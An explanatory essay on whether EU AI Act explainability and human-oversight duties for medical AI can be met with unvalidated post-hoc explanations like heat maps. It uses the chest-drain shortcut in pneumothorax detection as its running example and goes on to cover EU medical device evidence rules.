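# Can explainability requirements for medical AI be met when explanation methods are not validated?

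## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would it take to trust one?

Medical AI devices are software products that use machine learning to find disease in a scan, sort urgent cases from routine ones or estimate a patient's risk. Many use deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and whose inner workings are hard to follow. The European Union's AI Act treats most medical AI devices as high-risk and requires suppliers to make the output interpretable to users and open to human oversight. A common response is to attach a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces after the fact. The best-known kind is the heat map, which colours the regions of a medical image that supposedly influenced the output most. Whether this satisfies the law depends partly on what the law requires and partly on whether the explanations are any good, which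 researchers have seldom tested as rigorously as they test the devices.

### The chest drain

A model might read chest X-rays and flag pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The model flags an image and displays a heat map next to it, and a doctor has to decide whether to believe the flag.

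Many hospital X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" come from patients who already had a drain in place, and a drain is often easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. A model trained to match these labels can therefore score well by detecting the drain rather than the collapsed lung. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) defines such shortcuts as spurious correlations between artefacts in images and diagnostic labels, and gives pen marks in photographs of skin lesions as another example.

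Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the effect in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They took an existing network that reproduced a well-known published model, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. The cases it had missed repeatedly included collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) without a drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax images showed one. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The network reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and only 0.77 on those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually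 benign, so the respectable overall figure came mostly from the patients who needed the model least. The radiologist found the problem by reviewing errors, without using a heat map.

Newer models have not escaped. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on X-rays in which 75% of the positive cases showed a drain and 75% of the negative ones did not. They then tested it on images where drain and disease disagree: collapsed lungs without a drain, and drains in patients without a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.23, far worse than chance, which means that the network usually ranked the drain above the disease. Kina and Petersen built the imbalance in on purpose, so their figure shows how bad the effect can get and not how bad it usually is. In MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and reports, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues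 (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap on ordinary data, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. (They also had reason to doubt some of their drain labels. Of five images they inspected by eye, three carried the label "no drain" and showed a drain.)

A developer who knows about the shortcut can reduce the model's reliance on it. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* compared several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays from one hospital. Those trained only on public data were strongly biased towards chest tubes, and marking the detached lung edge in the training images reduced the bias considerably. But a doctor reading the result has the X-ray, a score and a heat map, and only the heat map might show her whether the tube produced the score.

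### Why nobody can read the answer off the parameters

A network like the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined has several million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process an X-ray, it multiplies the brightness of the pixels by some of these parameters, adds up the products, sets negative sums to zero and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own parameters. After about a hundred layers, the network outputs a score.

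All of these numbers can be inspected, but they are hard to interpret because no single parameter stands for "drain" or "lung edge". A parameter's contribution to the score depends on the output of all the earlier layers for that particular image. Any pattern a person would recognise is spread over many parameters, most of which also help detect other patterns. Someone could therefore recompute the score by hand and still not know whether the drain affected it.

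Some researchers therefore look for larger units inside the network. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit for this drain shortcut. A second network breaks the internal activity of an X-ray model into separate features. For each feature, an auditor sees a row of X-rays, marked to show the patches that activate it most strongly, and judges whether the feature tracks the lung edge, ordinary anatomy or something extraneous. This is slow work for developers, and it describes the model in general, so it does not tell a doctor how the model read a particular patient's X-ray.

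An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem because a person can follow its computation. For example, a rule that adds one point for each of five risk factors and recommends a scan at three points needs no separate explanation. Such models are rare in imaging research. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published up to the end of 2024 and found that 21 (5.7%) relied on an intrinsically interpretable model, 305 (82.2%) used post-hoc explanations, and the rest combined the two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) concludes that any claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs to be checked. It gives the example of attention weights (numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others), which researchers once regarded as a built-in explanation,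 until later experiments cast doubt on this. The five-factor rule would easily pass such a check, but a large network with one readable component may not.

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms:

- Heat maps, also called saliency maps, give each part of an image a number for its share in the output and draw the numbers as colours. The simplest method calculates how strongly the score would react to a slight change in each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, does a similar calculation on a late and much coarser layer of the network and stretches the result back over the picture.
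- Feature scores do the same for data in a table, such as age or blood pressure. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one patient, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a rule borrowed from game theory.
- Counterfactuals describe a small change to the input that would reverse the output, for instance the same X-ray without the tube and now without the flag.
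- Similar cases are earlier images, with known diagnoses, that the model represents in much the same way as the new one.
- Written rationales are sentences such as "pleural line visible at the top of the left lung", which a text-generating component produces.

Of the 305 post-hoc studies in the review by Fotopoulos and colleagues, just over half (163) relied mainly on visualisation. Another 111 relied mainly on feature scores, while seven used text and six used similar cases.

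### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the heat map highlights the edge of the collapsed lung, where a radiologist would also look. The map is reassuring because it has what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, meaning that people find it convincing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's process for reaching its output. If the model based its score on the drain, the map is plausible but unfaithful.

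Now suppose the glow sits on the drain. If the drain did produce the score, this heat map is the faithful one and the more valuable one, even though the radiologist finds it odd and may conclude that it is broken. It shows that she should not rely on the model for the next patient, who has no drain yet. The flag for the current patient may well be correct, since most patients with drains do have a pneumothorax.

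A clinician cannot tell whether a saliency map is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful, they would not need the explanation. Even an expert's judgement of a map measures only its plausibility. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation to be potentially "the worst-case scenario" when someone relies on it to make a consequential decision.

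The two properties are easy to confuse in practice. *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (Yuan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that heat maps for pneumothorax often miss the diseased area. The researchers mirrored and enlarged one radiologist's outline to make a template of the places where a pneumothorax can occur, then deleted everything outside it from each heat map. Overlap with the true lesions nearly doubled, rising by 97.8% on average, but the classifier did not change. If it had been responding to something outside the template, such as the outer part of a tube or a marker in the corner of the film, the procedure would have removed the evidence and raised the map's overlap score. The edited maps may be better at showing where the disease is, but the editing can only remove information about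 the model.

In real images, unlike in the example, the inner end of a chest drain lies in the same space as the air it removes. A coarse heat map may therefore cover both the tube and the lung edge, leaving it unclear which one the model used.

Even "what the model used" needs careful definition. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, without changing the trained network, the AUC on the conflicting images rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The inner layers had evidently encoded evidence of the disease all along, but the final step gave the drain more weight. So a map of everything those layers respond to could correctly highlight the lung edge and still mislead the doctor about what decided the score. Because nobody can observe the decision process directly, every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding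 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect no method to be perfectly faithful and ask for evidence that a method is faithful enough for the particular model and kind of case.

### What a developer can claim for a heat map

Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, describe explainability as "a family of claims". Asking which of these claims a given heat map is meant to support clears up much of the confusion.

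If a post-hoc explanation is meant to show what the model used, the evidence for that has to come from experiments on the model, not from radiologists' opinions. One test is to erase the highlighted region, or to paint out a chest drain while leaving the lung alone, and see whether the score drops. Another is to scramble the network's parameters. If the map of highlighted regions looks the same afterwards, it cannot have depended on what the network had learned.

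A developer may instead claim that the map shows where the disease is. The right test of that claim is how closely the coloured area matches radiologists' outlines in patients whose images were not used to develop the model. But the map is then a second diagnostic output, and it seems to need the same proof of accuracy as the flag. The claim could also be true of a map with no connection to the flag, such as one drawn by a separate program.

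The claim may instead be that the map helps clinicians notice when the AI is wrong. Showing this requires a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases under different conditions and researchers score their answers against a reference standard. The study should compare the AI with the map to the AI without it, because a comparison with no AI at all could attribute the model's accuracy to the map. It also has to include enough cases that the AI gets wrong. Whether clinicians like the map is a separate question, since they could rate it highly even if it didn't change their diagnoses. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) collected both ratings and diagnoses. Radiologists diagnosed X-rays first with the model's score alone and then with a saliency map added, and they also rated whether they found the map useful.

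An explanation method that succeeds on one claim may fail on another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to the model's errors, but the highlights would still misrepresent how the model works. Conversely, a perfectly faithful map may be too faint or complicated for a busy doctor to use.

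Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration have proposed testing these properties separately. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) would check an explanation for consistency under small changes to the image, then for plausibility, then for fidelity (their word for faithfulness), and finally for usefulness to medical professionals. They set no pass marks, but suggest that explanations which fail an early check need not go on to tests with clinicians. This order is open to objection because it would filter out the maps most likely to reveal a fault. A heat map that correctly highlights the drain, for example, would fail on plausibility. They recognise that this can happen, and describe a map that scores low on plausibility but correctly reflects the reasoning of a flawed classifier.

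Most published explanations have not been tested this rigorously. Fotopoulos and colleagues found no validation of the explanation in 178 of their 371 cancer-imaging studies. The most common form of validation was asking experts or users, and only ten studies relied on quantitative metrics. Among the 14 mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed, five offered only maps that looked right, and none included a reader study. Reader studies were somewhat more common in dental imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reported a reader-study component in 16 studies, about a quarter of those it covered. Eight of the dental studies evaluated explanations quantitatively, but none of those evaluations met the review's definition of a formal faithfulness test.

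The pattern extends well beyond medicine. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify 128 (0.7%) that tested explanations on people. Because they searched titles and abstracts for particular phrases, they will have missed some papers that did so, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%.

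*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) lists guidance on interpreting outputs and measures for human oversight among the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A manufacturer could offer the same heat map in support of both, and so meet a legal duty on paper with a tool that nobody had shown to work. The doctor would see colours over the lung edge, take them for the model's reasons and trust a device that had actually detected a tube.

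## What does EU law require to be explained, and to whom?

The AI Act imposes general duties and does not mention heat maps. A manufacturer who adds them to a chest X-ray device to comply has chosen one way of meeting those duties.

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside organisation to assess the product before sale. Most diagnostic AI software meets both conditions, because the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation, to assess it before it may carry the CE mark. The Act calls the company that supplies the system the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer. The high-risk rules will apply to makers of medical devices from 2 August 2028.

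### What the provider has to supply

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to make the workings of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. It defines sufficiency only indirectly, by requiring the type and degree of transparency to be appropriate for the provider and the deployer to meet their other obligations under the Act. Because transparency here is a means to proper use, the amount a device needs depends on what its users have to do with it.

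The rest of the article covers the instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give the performance for particular groups of patients.

This would already help a good deal with the chest drain. If a provider knew that its device did much worse on collapsed lungs without a drain, as the network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined did, it would have to disclose this. The disclosure might help a doctor more than a heat map would, since she can see for herself whether her patient has a drain. The drain is now so well documented that the provider of a pneumothorax detector could hardly call it unforeseeable. But a provider can't warn of a shortcut in the instructions until somebody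 has looked for it and found it.

Two items in the list of required contents deal directly with explanation, and both begin with "where applicable". One covers the system's technical capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output". This most naturally means that a provider must describe an explanation feature only if the device has one. The other covers information that enables deployers to interpret the output. "Where applicable" is odder here, because the opening paragraph of Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output of every high-risk system. Perhaps the drafters were thinking of outputs simple enough to interpret without guidance.

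Another item, which has no such qualification, requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures, including the technical measures "put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". This gives only weak support to the view that every device needs an explanation tool, because the provider must describe the measures it has put in place, but the item does not specify which measures it needs.

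The requirement that instructions be correct may matter more for heat maps than either of the "where applicable" items. If the instructions for a device state that the coloured area shows what the model based its output on, that statement is false when the map is unfaithful, and a provider who had never tested the map would have no grounds for making it. This gives a notified body a reason to ask for evidence of faithfulness, although the word does not appear in the Act. But the provider can easily avoid making the claim by writing that the map "highlights regions that may merit attention", which commits it to almost nothing and leaves the doctor to draw her own conclusion from the colours.

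Recital 72 of the Act gives the purpose of these requirements. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. This one refers to enabling deployers to "understand how the AI system works", evaluate its functionality and comprehend its strengths and limitations. It goes on to describe instructions for use, with illustrative examples of limitations where appropriate, and adds that they should help deployers choose the right system. Although understanding how a system works sounds more demanding than interpreting its output, the recital describes knowledge about the device in general and doesn't mention explaining the flag on a particular X-ray.

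Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and a declaration of the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. It sets no minimum accuracy, even for diagnosis. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

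Article 15 could be read as covering explanations. The heat map is part of the system, so a map that shifts when nothing relevant in the image has changed looks like one of the "errors, faults or inconsistencies" to which the system must be as resilient as possible. The Commission must also encourage methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", and faithfulness could be one of those. A provider would reply that the accuracy it must declare is that of the flag, and nothing in the article contradicts this, so the provider need not declare how often the map is right.

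### What the overseer has to be able to do

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. A provider could, for example, tell the hospital to have radiologists read each X-ray before they see the flag. Whichever it chooses, the system must reach the hospital in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

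- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- correctly interpret the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available";
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
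- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

A radiologist can easily stop a device that flags X-rays, and she is always free to ignore a flag. But she may have no good reason to ignore one flag and accept the next. The duty to let her decide achieves little unless she can also detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly, which a heat map is supposed to enable her to do.

The clause on correct interpretation is the only place in the article where interpretation tools appear, and it refers to them as an example of something to take into account. It does not name a method, require that one exist or set a level of reliability for it. The clause on automation bias is weaker than it may look. It requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, and a person can be fully aware of it and still give in to it. (Whether warnings and training reduce automation bias is a question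 for experiments with clinicians.)

Under Article 26, the hospital must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use.

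A faithful explanation could help a hospital notice a problem with the device. If radiologists see over several weeks that the map keeps highlighting chest drains, the hospital has a reason to suspect the device and a duty to act. If the map is unfaithful and always highlights the edge of the lung, the same hospital sees weeks of reassuring images. It has probably broken no rule, because Article 26 does not require it to test the provider's explanations, which few hospitals could do anyway.

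### Is a score with good instructions enough?

A provider might sell the pneumothorax detector with thorough instructions and a score for each output, but no explanation feature. Whether this is lawful depends largely on what it means to "interpret" an output. It could mean knowing how likely a collapsed lung is in this kind of patient given the score, or knowing why the model produced that score. The Act does not define the word, and three readings of the duty are possible.

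On the most lenient reading of Article 13, good instructions and performance data are enough. Doctors already interpret laboratory results this way. To interpret a potassium result, a doctor does not need to know how the analyser works. She needs to know the normal range, the size of the measurement error and what can distort the result, such as blood cells that burst in the tube and release their potassium. A drain on an X-ray can distort an AI system's output in a similar way. This reading also fits the rest of the article, which is mostly about instructions, and gives "where applicable" its ordinary meaning.

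If the accompanying documents were always enough to satisfy Article 13, its opening paragraph would be redundant, because that paragraph governs how providers design and develop the system, while separate paragraphs govern the documents. Article 14 raises a similar difficulty. Overseers must be able to detect unexpected performance, but a document written before the device went on sale can describe only expected problems. Instructions might be enough for a simple device with well-understood failures, but probably not for every device.

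A much stricter reading is that each output needs its own technical explanation. One argument for this reading is that the overseer must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", and someone deciding about one patient arguably needs information about that patient's result. The references to interpretation tools and to information that helps explain the output also show that the legislators had such explanations in mind.

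Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act qualify their references to explanation and interpretation with "for example", "available" and "where applicable", which suggests that they don't impose a universal duty. Article 86, by contrast, explicitly grants a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but only for some high-risk systems. This contrast is not decisive, because Article 86 protects the people affected by a decision, while Articles 13 and 14 serve the professionals who use the system. Still, it makes an unwritten duty to explain every output hard to defend.

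The stricter reading also has a practical defect. A map unrelated to the flag could satisfy a duty to supply an explanation if that duty set no condition on quality. To exclude such maps, one must rely on the requirement that overseers can *correctly* interpret the output. Compliance then depends on whether they can do so, and an explanation is only one possible way to help them.

That leads to a reading on which the provider must show that overseers can do what Article 14 lists. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

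1. The system must reach the hospital in a form that enables overseers to interpret its output correctly and to detect anomalies.
2. Under Article 11, the technical documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, and these include Articles 13 and 14.
3. So the documentation must demonstrate that the system enables overseers to do these things.

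The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, restates the Article 11 requirement while simplifying the paperwork for smaller companies. Both premises come almost directly from the text, and the conclusion follows, but how much it requires remains open. A provider can argue that "enabled" means given the means, that the hospital is responsible if a radiologist who has the means still makes an error, because the hospital has to supply competent and trained people, and that "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for judgement. The Act also doesn't specify whether a demonstration requires a reader study, a small usability test or a few reasoned paragraphs in the file.

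Even so, this reading fits the text best. It gives the design requirement a practical effect without making something introduced by "for example" mandatory. Under this reading, no provider has to supply a heat map, but a provider who relies on one to enable correct interpretation has to show that it does so. On the lenient reading, the map is optional and its quality hardly matters, apart from what the instructions claim for it. On the strict reading, a worthless map might count as compliance. No court can have applied these articles to a medical device yet, so a manufacturer planning for 2028 has to guess which reading its notified body will adopt.

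### What a patient can demand

The requirements so far concern information the company gives to the hospital and its staff. The patient whose X-ray the device analysed is in a much weaker position.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions from the deployer, which here would be the hospital. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which sets out sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public services. An ordinary diagnostic device is high-risk through Annex I and is not on that list, so the right does not cover it. A missed collapsed lung could easily meet the other conditions, which are that the hospital bases a decision on the AI system's output and that the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

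Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. A patient whom an AI system placed low in the queue at an emergency department could therefore invoke Article 86, but a patient whose scan an AI system misread could not. The boundary is not always clear, because some X-ray software moves suspected pneumothoraces to the top of the radiologist's worklist, and a lawyer could argue that this is emergency triage.

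Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk AI system only if the system is listed in Annex III and makes or assists in decisions about them. So the AI Act does not require a hospital to tell a patient that software read her X-ray, although national rules on informed consent may.

Where Article 86 applies, it requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could probably comply in a few sentences, saying that the software flagged the X-ray and that a radiologist looked at it, saw no lung edge, and decided against treatment. The article does not require the hospital to explain why the software flagged the X-ray.

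Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, gives people a different right, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that conclusion.

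The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The agency had to give the explanation in a concise and intelligible form, and a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, as a counterfactual explanation does. If the agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy.

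This ruling is more demanding than anything in the AI Act because the explanation must cover the principles "actually" applied. An explanation of principles that the system did not apply fails the test however sensible it sounds, so the Court in effect required explanations to be faithful as well as intelligible. This would be hard to apply to an AI system that reads X-rays. A customer can understand "With a higher income you would have got the contract", and the agency can check it by running the calculation again. But the inputs to a neural network that reads images are pixels, and changing a few thousand of them in a way that means something to a patient requires a further model, which somebody would have to validate. The hospital would also depend on the system's provider for the explanation, whereas Dun & Bradstreet ran its own scoring.

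The GDPR right to an explanation usually does not apply to medical AI, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a radiologist reviews the software's flag and decides, the decision is hers. But in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself, because the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. If a department's radiologists almost never departed from the software, a patient could similarly argue that the flag was the decision. Whether that argument would succeed in medicine is an open question, but it would give hospitals a legal reason to want evidence that their doctors sometimes overrule the device.

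### The new timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) moved the date to 2 August 2028 but did not change Articles 13, 14, 15, 26 or 86.

Devices already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model, so a hospital could buy another copy of an unchanged pneumothorax detector with an untested heat map in 2029, and Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Many European hospitals are public, but whether they count as public authorities for this purpose may well be disputed. Software also changes often, and a retrained model could lose its exemption.

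To limit duplicate requirements, the amendment allows the Commission to restrict the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law listed in Section A of Annex I, which includes those on medical devices, already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. These restrictions must not lower the overall level of protection.

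The effect on explanations will depend on what the Commission regards as equivalent. It would be fairly easy to argue that parts of Article 13 are duplicates, because the Medical Devices Regulation has long required instructions for use. It would be hard to argue that the Regulation already covers all of Article 14, because it dates from 2017 and contains nothing about automation bias.

In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the Parliament and the Council cite the "delayed availability of standards" as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The Act sets its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into specifications engineers can follow. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed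 to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on one for logging, transparency and human oversight (draft prEN 18229-1).

That standard could matter more than any of the arguments about wording. If a documented interpretation feature is enough to meet it, most providers will supply only a heat map. If it requires a test with representative users, the reading based on demonstrated ability will apply in practice. The Digital Omnibus also obliges the Commission to request further standardisation documents that cover the AI Act and the product laws together, so that a device maker would not have to prove similar things twice. The Commission's guidelines on how the two sets of rules fit together are due by 1 August 2027.

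Until a standard exists, the provider and the notified body must agree on what "sufficiently transparent" means for a given device. Different notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether the same heat map meets that requirement. Notified bodies for medical devices may also check the AI requirements if they meet conditions on independence and expertise, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force.

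### The proposal to take medical devices out

A second change, still under discussion, would go much further. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's medical device laws (COM(2025) 1023) that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few parts of the Act apply directly to Section B products: the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, some final provisions and, under certain conditions, the articles on regulatory sandboxes. Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and any replacement would have to come from device law.

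The Parliament had already tried to move medical devices to Section B through the Digital Omnibus, voting for the change by a large majority on 26 March 2026, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules in force. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, acknowledged in May that the Council's position had prevailed. The legislators moved only machinery. The industry then sought the same change for medical devices through the device revision.

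Its argument is mostly that a device maker under both laws has to satisfy two overlapping sets of requirements. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the existing device rules even without the AI Act. Such costs affect small firms most, and the European Commission estimates that small and medium-sized enterprises make up around 90% of the more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that the Parliament's version would keep human oversight, transparency and the other safeguards, and that specialised notified bodies would check them as part of the ordinary device assessment.

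When a product moves to Section B, the safeguards survive only if someone writes them into the sectoral law. What the Commission must do varies by sector. Under the Digital Omnibus, it must adopt rules for machinery by 2 August 2028 that "ensure" that the relevant high-risk requirements "are reflected", with a consistent level of protection. For civil aviation, which was in Section B from the start, it need only take the requirements "into account" when it makes new rules. If medical devices were moved with the machinery wording, something close to Articles 13 and 14 should reappear in device law. The aviation wording would leave much more to the Commission's discretion.

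Even the stronger wording leaves out Article 26. For machinery, only the requirements on system design and a few provider duties, such as quality management and incident reporting, must reappear. If medical devices followed the same model, providers would still have to make oversight possible, but there would be no equivalent of the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent, trained people to it.

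The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, opposes the exemptions. When the Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026, the association warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent checks, so they have an interest in keeping them, while MedTech Europe's members have an interest in the exemptions. Regardless of these interests, if the AI Act's requirements cease to apply before equivalent ones exist, no rule will specifically require in the meantime that a doctor can interpret the output.

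The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December the Council adopted its negotiating position. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement issued the same day, criticises that position for lowering the safety requirements for AI. Both institutions therefore seem willing to relax the AI rules for devices in some form, although the Council had resisted this in the spring. They still have to agree on a single text.

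A manufacturer designing a pneumothorax detector now cannot know whether Articles 13 and 14 will apply to the detector in August 2028, or whether a delegated act will have narrowed them or rules in device law will have replaced them. Until then, medical device law determines what evidence the manufacturer must supply before selling the detector. The main requirement is a clinical evaluation showing that the device is safe and performs as claimed.

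## What evidence do medical device regulators ask for, and does it cover explanations?

A clinical evaluation starts from the intended purpose, the use that the manufacturer claims for the device. The maker of a pneumothorax detector might write that its software assists radiologists in detecting pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays of adults. The manufacturer then has to supply evidence that covers the task, users and patients named in that statement. Under Article 61 of the Medical Devices Regulation, the manufacturer specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence the device needs, and the notified body checks the justification.

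The sentence does not mention the heat map. The manufacturer could leave the map out, add that the software displays the regions that influenced its result, or add that the software shows where the pneumothorax is. This choice determines most of what the manufacturer has to prove about the map.

### The EU chain of proof

*Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the evidence for software into three components: valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. It was issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of representatives of the member states. The guidance is not legally binding, but notified bodies have to take it into account.

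Valid clinical association means that the software's output corresponds to a real condition of the patient, and that the medical community accepts the connection or the scientific literature supports it. In one of the guidance's examples, the maker of software that detects irregular heartbeats from stethoscope recordings has to show that abnormal heart sounds are associated with irregular heartbeats. The manufacturer of the pneumothorax detector can easily meet this requirement by citing the literature, because any radiology textbook describes the thin line of the lung edge with no lung markings beyond it.

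But chest drains are also associated with pneumothorax, so the detector could be relying on them instead. The literature on lung edges supports the detector only if it reads lung edges, which the manufacturer assumes but nobody has yet established.

The heat map fits this component badly. MDCG defines the association as one between an output and "a clinical condition or physiological state". Colours meant to mark the collapsed lung refer to such a condition, but colours meant to show what the model used refer to a computation inside the software, and studies of lungs have no bearing on that computation.

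Even for the claim that the coloured area is where the disease is, the literature supporting the flag would not be enough. The manufacturer would need evidence about coloured areas, because evidence for one output does not carry over to another output of the same software. MDCG gives the similar example of a sleep app whose maker claims that it both measures sleep quality and predicts whether a patient will benefit from CPAP, a treatment for sleep apnoea that keeps the airway open with pressurised air. The link between sleep quality and general well-being is well established, but the link between sleep quality and the success of CPAP is not, so the maker has to produce the missing data.

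Technical performance is the software's ability to generate "the intended output" accurately, reliably and precisely from the input data. The manufacturer can show this using X-rays that hospitals have already collected. MDCG also lists generalisability, meaning that performance on the test data carries over to the broader population the device is for. An assessor who knew about chest drains could cite this to ask for separate results on patients without a drain, since they belong to the intended population. The guidance does not mention hidden subgroups like this, so the assessor would have to think of asking.

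The test the heat map must pass depends on what the manufacturer specifies as the intended output. If the specification is "compute Grad-CAM on the last suitable layer and overlay the result on the image", a routine software test can confirm that the program does this. The map would pass even if someone scrambled the network's parameters, because the program would still apply the formula correctly. If the specification is "highlight the regions that determined the score", the manufacturer has to compare the map with what the score actually depends on, for instance by erasing regions and running the model again. Both specifications describe the same picture on the radiologist's screen, and the guidance does not require a manufacturer to choose the second.

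Clinical performance is the most demanding component. The manufacturer must show that the device produces clinically relevant output for the intended patients, under the intended conditions and with every intended group of users. Typical measures are sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs that the software flags), specificity (the share of healthy patients that it does not flag) and the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. A retrospective analysis of stored images is often enough, but MDCG warns that the manufacturer may need a prospective study, which follows new patients, if the output affects decisions about patient management.

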